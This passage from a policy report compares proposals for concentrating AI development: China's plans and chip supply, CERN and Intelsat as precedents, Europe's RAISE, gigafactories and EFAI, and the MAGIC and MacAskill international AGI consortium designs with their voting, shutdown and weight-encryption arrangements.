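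The benefit would also be smaller because the pooled chips would be a mixture of Huawei's and Nvidia's, which are hard to combine in one training run, and because many of them serve customers. Growth matters even more than the starting point. If the pooled project doubled its compute every year while OpenAI quadrupled its own, OpenAI's advantage would grow from 2.2 times to 8.7 times in two years. The state has good reason to concentrate on chips first, because a merger would give China a single gain, while a domestic EUV machine could raise its growth rate for many years.

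### Is there a national AGI project?

The most direct evidence for a Chinese national AI project is the new five-year plan's pledge to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China says this is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. The Party has also centralised its control of science, and AI has been on the list of state science megaprojects since 2017.

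But a call to explore development paths is much weaker than an order to build something. The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that AGI gets less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, and suggests that the planners don't understand how important it is. Trivium China's explanation is that the government may not be convinced that building ever larger models is the only route to general AI, and may not want to tie national strategy to a disputed idea. If so, waiting would be sensible, because China could let a rival pay to find out which method works and then copy it.

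The rest of the plan mainly promotes wide use of AI. It calls for AI throughout the economy and for datasets in fields such as energy, manufacturing and healthcare. A related programme subsidises consumers who buy AI-powered devices. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is treating AI as a general-purpose technology and prioritising practical uses rather than focusing only on the frontier. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, also expects heavy investment in applications such as robots, but warns that enthusiasm for AI doesn't guarantee success.

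China is building a shared supply chain for its competing labs but has not merged them, though Western headlines can give a different impression. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) is about the lithography machine in Shenzhen. Better chips would help Chinese AI, but they would go to many companies and also into phones and weapons.

China could be hiding an AGI project, since it kept the Shenzhen laboratory out of the news for years. The public record is therefore weaker evidence against a secret project in China than it would be in the United States. But an AGI project would be harder to hide than a laboratory, because it would have to take chips from companies that already want more of them. A quarter of all Chinese-owned chips would give the project only about a ninth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, and the cloud companies' customers would probably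 notice the shortage.

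## International consortia: CERN, Intelsat and the AI proposals modelled on them

Neither the United States nor China has merged its leading AI labs, and most other countries have no frontier lab. These countries could pool resources with one another or try to join the United States in a shared project. People who propose this usually model it on either CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites.

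Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* explains that CERN's founders chose Switzerland to keep the laboratory neutral and open to other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) is the fullest account of Intelsat as a precedent for AI. CERN and Intelsat had very different terms.

| | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1954, by 12 European states | 1964, by the United States, European states, Canada, Japan and Australia |
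| Purpose | Particle physics, with no military work | A commercial satellite network |
| Money | Members pay according to national income, over a billion Swiss francs a year in total | Members invested capital, paid for the service and shared the returns |
| Votes | One per member | In proportion to use, with about 61% for the United States at first |
| Results | Published | Free to members |
| Exclusive position | Has the most powerful collider, because its American competitors closed | Had a near-monopoly on international satellite links for over a decade |

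### Why CERN gives no member an exclusive capability

A collider accelerates particles and smashes them together. Higher energies usually require a bigger machine, and two small colliders can't do the work of one large one, so CERN has a physical reason to concentrate its equipment. Its Large Hadron Collider fills a 27-kilometre tunnel and cost more than 4 billion francs, too much for most members to consider paying alone.

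CERN became the only laboratory of its kind without a treaty requiring it. The United States competed with it for decades, but Congress cancelled the largest American collider in 1993, when it was partly built and far over budget, and the last American rival closed in 2011.

CERN doesn't give its member states a capability that other countries lack. Scientists from many countries run the experiments together, and CERN's convention requires it to publish the results or make them generally available. The teams analyse their own data first but release much of it later. The United States isn't a member, but it helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, and American physicists are among its largest groups of users. A government that seized the site would need foreign specialists to run the collider, and it could already read the results without seizing it.

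An AI project would differ from CERN in two ways. Many organizations can buy as much computing power as they can afford, and several companies already spend more on it every year than the Large Hadron Collider cost. A training run also produces a model its owner can use, whereas a collider produces knowledge about particles. If a "CERN for AI" published its models, outsiders would have them too, as they had the human genome. Keeping them secret would mean abandoning CERN's rule of publishing results, which prevents its members from gaining an exclusive capability.

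### How Intelsat got its monopoly and lost it

Intelsat began as an alternative to concentration through the market. In 1960, the telephone company AT&T told American regulators that it planned a global satellite system. Forethought thinks this would probably have become a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries. The American government wanted to connect poorer countries too, to win their support against the Soviet Union. In 1962, Congress therefore created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees on its 15-member board. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, managed Intelsat for Intelsat's first 15 years and hired other companies to build the satellites.

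Intelsat's founders set voting shares by estimating how much each country would use the network. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but 61% fits its other figures better. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. A share of 61% would then fall to 50.6%, close to the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that Forethought reports, while a share of 60.1% would fall below half.

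The United States could block any decision at Intelsat, but important ones needed 12.5% of the votes beyond its own. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so European members could delay these decisions but couldn't block them alone.

Intelsat's founding agreements committed members to a single global system and ruled out regional ones. European governments considered threatening to build a rival, but they had neither the technology nor the rockets. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it in 1974 only if the two countries didn't use it commercially. Intelsat's monopoly therefore depended on American control of launches as well as on the treaty.

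Both supports weakened. To get a quick deal in 1964, the United States had promised to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share of votes at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and set out a procedure for approving separate systems. Europe developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. In 1984 the American government decided to allow private competitors to Intelsat. Regional satellites took customers in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables took more in the 1990s. Intelsat's rules required it to charge the same prices in poor countries, so it could not cut prices only where it faced competition. Its members privatised it in 2001.

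Intelsat's monopoly had limits even at its strongest. Armed forces built their own satellites, and the Soviet Union launched a small rival network in 1971. Members also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, so the organisation spread the technology among countries that later competed with it.

### Europe's "CERN for AI"

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she wanted to replicate CERN's success in AI. She announced €200 billion of investment, most of it private money that the Commission hoped to attract. Of the total, €20 billion was for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. By December 2026 her announcement had led to several separate programmes rather than one laboratory.

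The programme that officially carries the name is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) describes as a virtual institute and CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes as a distributed network. It supports scientists who use AI, and another €600 million will pay for their access to the gigafactories, according to CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research*. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind were among the organisations that pledged help to RAISE in October 2026. Because RAISE relies partly on gifts from frontier companies, it is not going to overtake them.

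The gigafactories are behind schedule. The EU invited bids for seven of them in July 2026 (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*), but Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports that construction has not begun. Potential builders doubt that enough customers want to train their own models. Public money would cover 34% of the cost of the chips and none of the cost of buildings, staff or electricity.

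The EU has also supported one attempt at a frontier model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition with a single winner. According to *Sovereign Compute*, an Italian-led group won it in June with a plan for an open model in all 24 official EU languages. The prize was up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for one year. The share was small because those supercomputers, like CERN's machines, serve many scientists.

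The newest plan is closer to a real laboratory. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit lab with more than €1 billion in initial support (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, and the governments plan to add 100 million hours of chip time a year. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that a public consortium will own the lab and that part of the private contribution will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The lab should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

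The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a much larger budget of €35 billion over three years. The table compares these sums with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, using an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| Plan | Money | Status in December 2026 | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|---|
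| RAISE pilot | €107 million | Under way | 1 day |
| Gigafactories | €5 billion promised by the EU, of which €1 billion is available | Waiting for construction | 11 days for the available money |
| EFAI | Over €1 billion | Launched, lab not yet open | 11 days |
| Centre for Future Generations' plan | €35 billion over three years | Proposal only | 1 year |

EFAI's chip time is equally modest. A hundred million chip-hours a year would keep about 11,400 chips running continuously. Even if each chip had the power of 2.5 H100s, together they would provide less than 2% of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. In November 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists complained in an open letter about "featherweight budgets" (IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026)).

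EFAI's founders have a reasonable answer, because they don't intend to compete on the size of language models. They want to study new learning methods and models that predict how the physical world behaves, which they consider too long-term for investors and too expensive for universities. A small lab could find something the leading labs have missed. But the founders have promised open science, and a company with a hundred times as many chips could probably copy and apply whatever the lab publishes, although the publication licences aren't settled.

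The Centre for Future Generations worries more about divided aims. In *the RAISE trilemma*, its advanced AI director, Max Reddel, says the Commission should choose between helping academics get compute, funding risky inventions and building a true frontier lab. Even a frontier lab with the full €35 billion would add a competitor without removing any. The precedent is Airbus, which European governments backed from 1970 to keep American firms from dominating the airliner market. It overtook Boeing about three decades later, leaving two large suppliers instead of one.

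### Exclusivity matters more than the budget

A consortium concentrates capability only if its members stop outside projects or absorb them. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a consortium that trains a model with three times as much compute as the largest private lab would be about five months ahead (log 3 / log 12 = 0.44 years).

- If the private labs carry on, its lead is five months.
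- If the members close or absorb every American lab, its nearest rivals are Chinese companies about seven months behind those labs, so its lead is about 12 months.
- If China joins and closes its labs too, no rival remains.

The budget is the same in all three cases. The third case depends on whether members can detect a hidden project, so a consortium seeking a monopoly also needs inspectors.

### The Multinational AGI Consortium

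Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a monopoly of this kind. Under an international treaty, only one highly secure facility in the world could legally develop advanced AI. Any country could join, and members would share the benefits, starting with scientific and medical discoveries. The consortium would also have to stop others from building advanced AI illegally, as *Taking control* (2023) makes explicit.

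Members would order cloud companies to prevent any training run above a set size outside the consortium. They would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues chose to control computing power because chips are physical objects and easier to count than ideas.

The suggested limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Roughly 290 H100s could do that much computation in 100 days, running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. About 55,000 times as many chips were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Inspectors would struggle to find a few hundred chips in a building also used for lawful computing, though they could easily find a giant data centre.

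Better algorithms would make enforcement harder still, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, a model that takes 290,000 chips to train today would take 290 chips to match three years from now.

MAGIC would also move slowly on purpose. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe systems as capable as existing ones, and would make them more powerful only if that worked. So although MAGIC would have no rivals, its AI might be less advanced than what competing companies would have built by then. A country that stayed outside the treaty could overtake it. Hausenloy and colleagues don't give a budget in their main description of the facility, and deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

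### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill tries to design a project that the United States might accept. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which provide essential parts of the chip supply chain. Other countries, including China, could buy in later. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope of making it easier for China to join.

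The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those companies could otherwise afford. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% together. Another 10% would go to all countries that obey the limits on training and don't attack members. Later members, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which lab to hire or when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes.

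This check would not constrain the United States at the start if only the founders' shares carried votes then. The United States would hold 52 of the 67 voting points, or 78%, and could make even major decisions alone. Other countries would have to buy 11 of the 23 points on sale to bring its share down to two thirds. MacAskill's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, which would mean at least six of the nine. But the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves this condition out, and without it the allies might have no real veto for years.

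**Physical control.** The project would put half of its data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of every founding country would be able to shut them all down. It would also encrypt the model's weights so that only six founders together could unlock them. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key *k* in a polynomial with random coefficients:

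*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Any six points determine the whole curve and therefore the key *k*, which is its value at *x* = 0. Five points leave every possible key equally likely.

This would protect a stored model well, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. A government with soldiers at the data centre could try to copy the weights at that point, unless the chips kept them hidden. MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse to let allies switch off its data centres. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

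**What the monopoly would cover.** Members could still train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project if they got its approval and let inspectors check that the model couldn't automate much of AI research. A run of that size would take about 290,000 H100s for 100 days, nearly all of Colossus 1. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains this exception by arguing that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Companies would have less reason to oppose such a project, and countries would have less reason to race.

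The restriction might still concentrate the most important capability in the project, because AI that speeds up research could give it a growing lead in everything else. But the same models write software for customers and speed up the labs' research, so a company might have to make its model worse at programming to pass the inspection. Forethought is also unsure whether these uses can technically be separated.

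MacAskill tentatively thinks this kind of project is feasible and desirable, but he has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks AI research may speed up less dramatically, and that companies may have enough commercial reason to make their systems safe.

### Objections and replies

A consortium would probably be slow. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among the main drawbacks and says it could make the project fall behind. He proposes starting with a few allies, leaving daily decisions to the United States and postponing the hardest disputes. Intelsat's founders did this and signed their first agreement two years after Congress created COMSAT. That is still a long time in AI, where rivals catch up in two to four months. Releasing each new model would also count as a major decision, so the members would have to negotiate when speed mattered most.

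Governments also want their money spent at home. The European Space Agency tries to give each country's firms contracts worth roughly what the country pays in, which keeps members interested but can mean choosing a worse supplier. Intelsat promised contracts in proportion to investment only when the price and quality were competitive. An AGI project could copy Intelsat's rule, but allies would probably get few research contracts because the leading labs are all in the United States. Their main industrial benefit would be their half of the data centres, though this would also create more sites and connections to guard.

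Each additional member country gives spies more people to recruit. The Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs reached Los Alamos with the British mission. Hausenloy and colleagues propose background checks, isolated computers and strict limits on what each researcher knows. They would also let many countries join the ban but admit only a few to the most sensitive research. This is sensible, but the excluded countries would have to trust that the others were sharing the benefits.

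The United States may be the hardest member to recruit, because it already has the leading labs and could keep control by itself. MacAskill replies that allies could share the cost, provide researchers and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. The United States chose to share control of Intelsat despite a large technical lead, because it wanted international support during the Cold War.

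That precedent is encouraging, but the American government controlled the rockets in 1964, whereas private companies own most of the chips today. An American promise also might not last, as Britain found when Congress overrode the Quebec Agreement. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Europe's bargaining position improved before Intelsat's renegotiation because its technology was catching up. If AGI gave the United States a decisive lead, its allies would renegotiate from a much weaker position.

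China has the least reason to accept the arrangement. MacAskill would offer countries outside the project a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. He would reserve 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. With about a sixth of the world's people, China would receive roughly 1% of the shares in return for giving up its own frontier models. It could buy more, but the United States would still have a majority. If China refused, the members would cut it off from AI-related trade, and it would have strong reason to continue its own programme.
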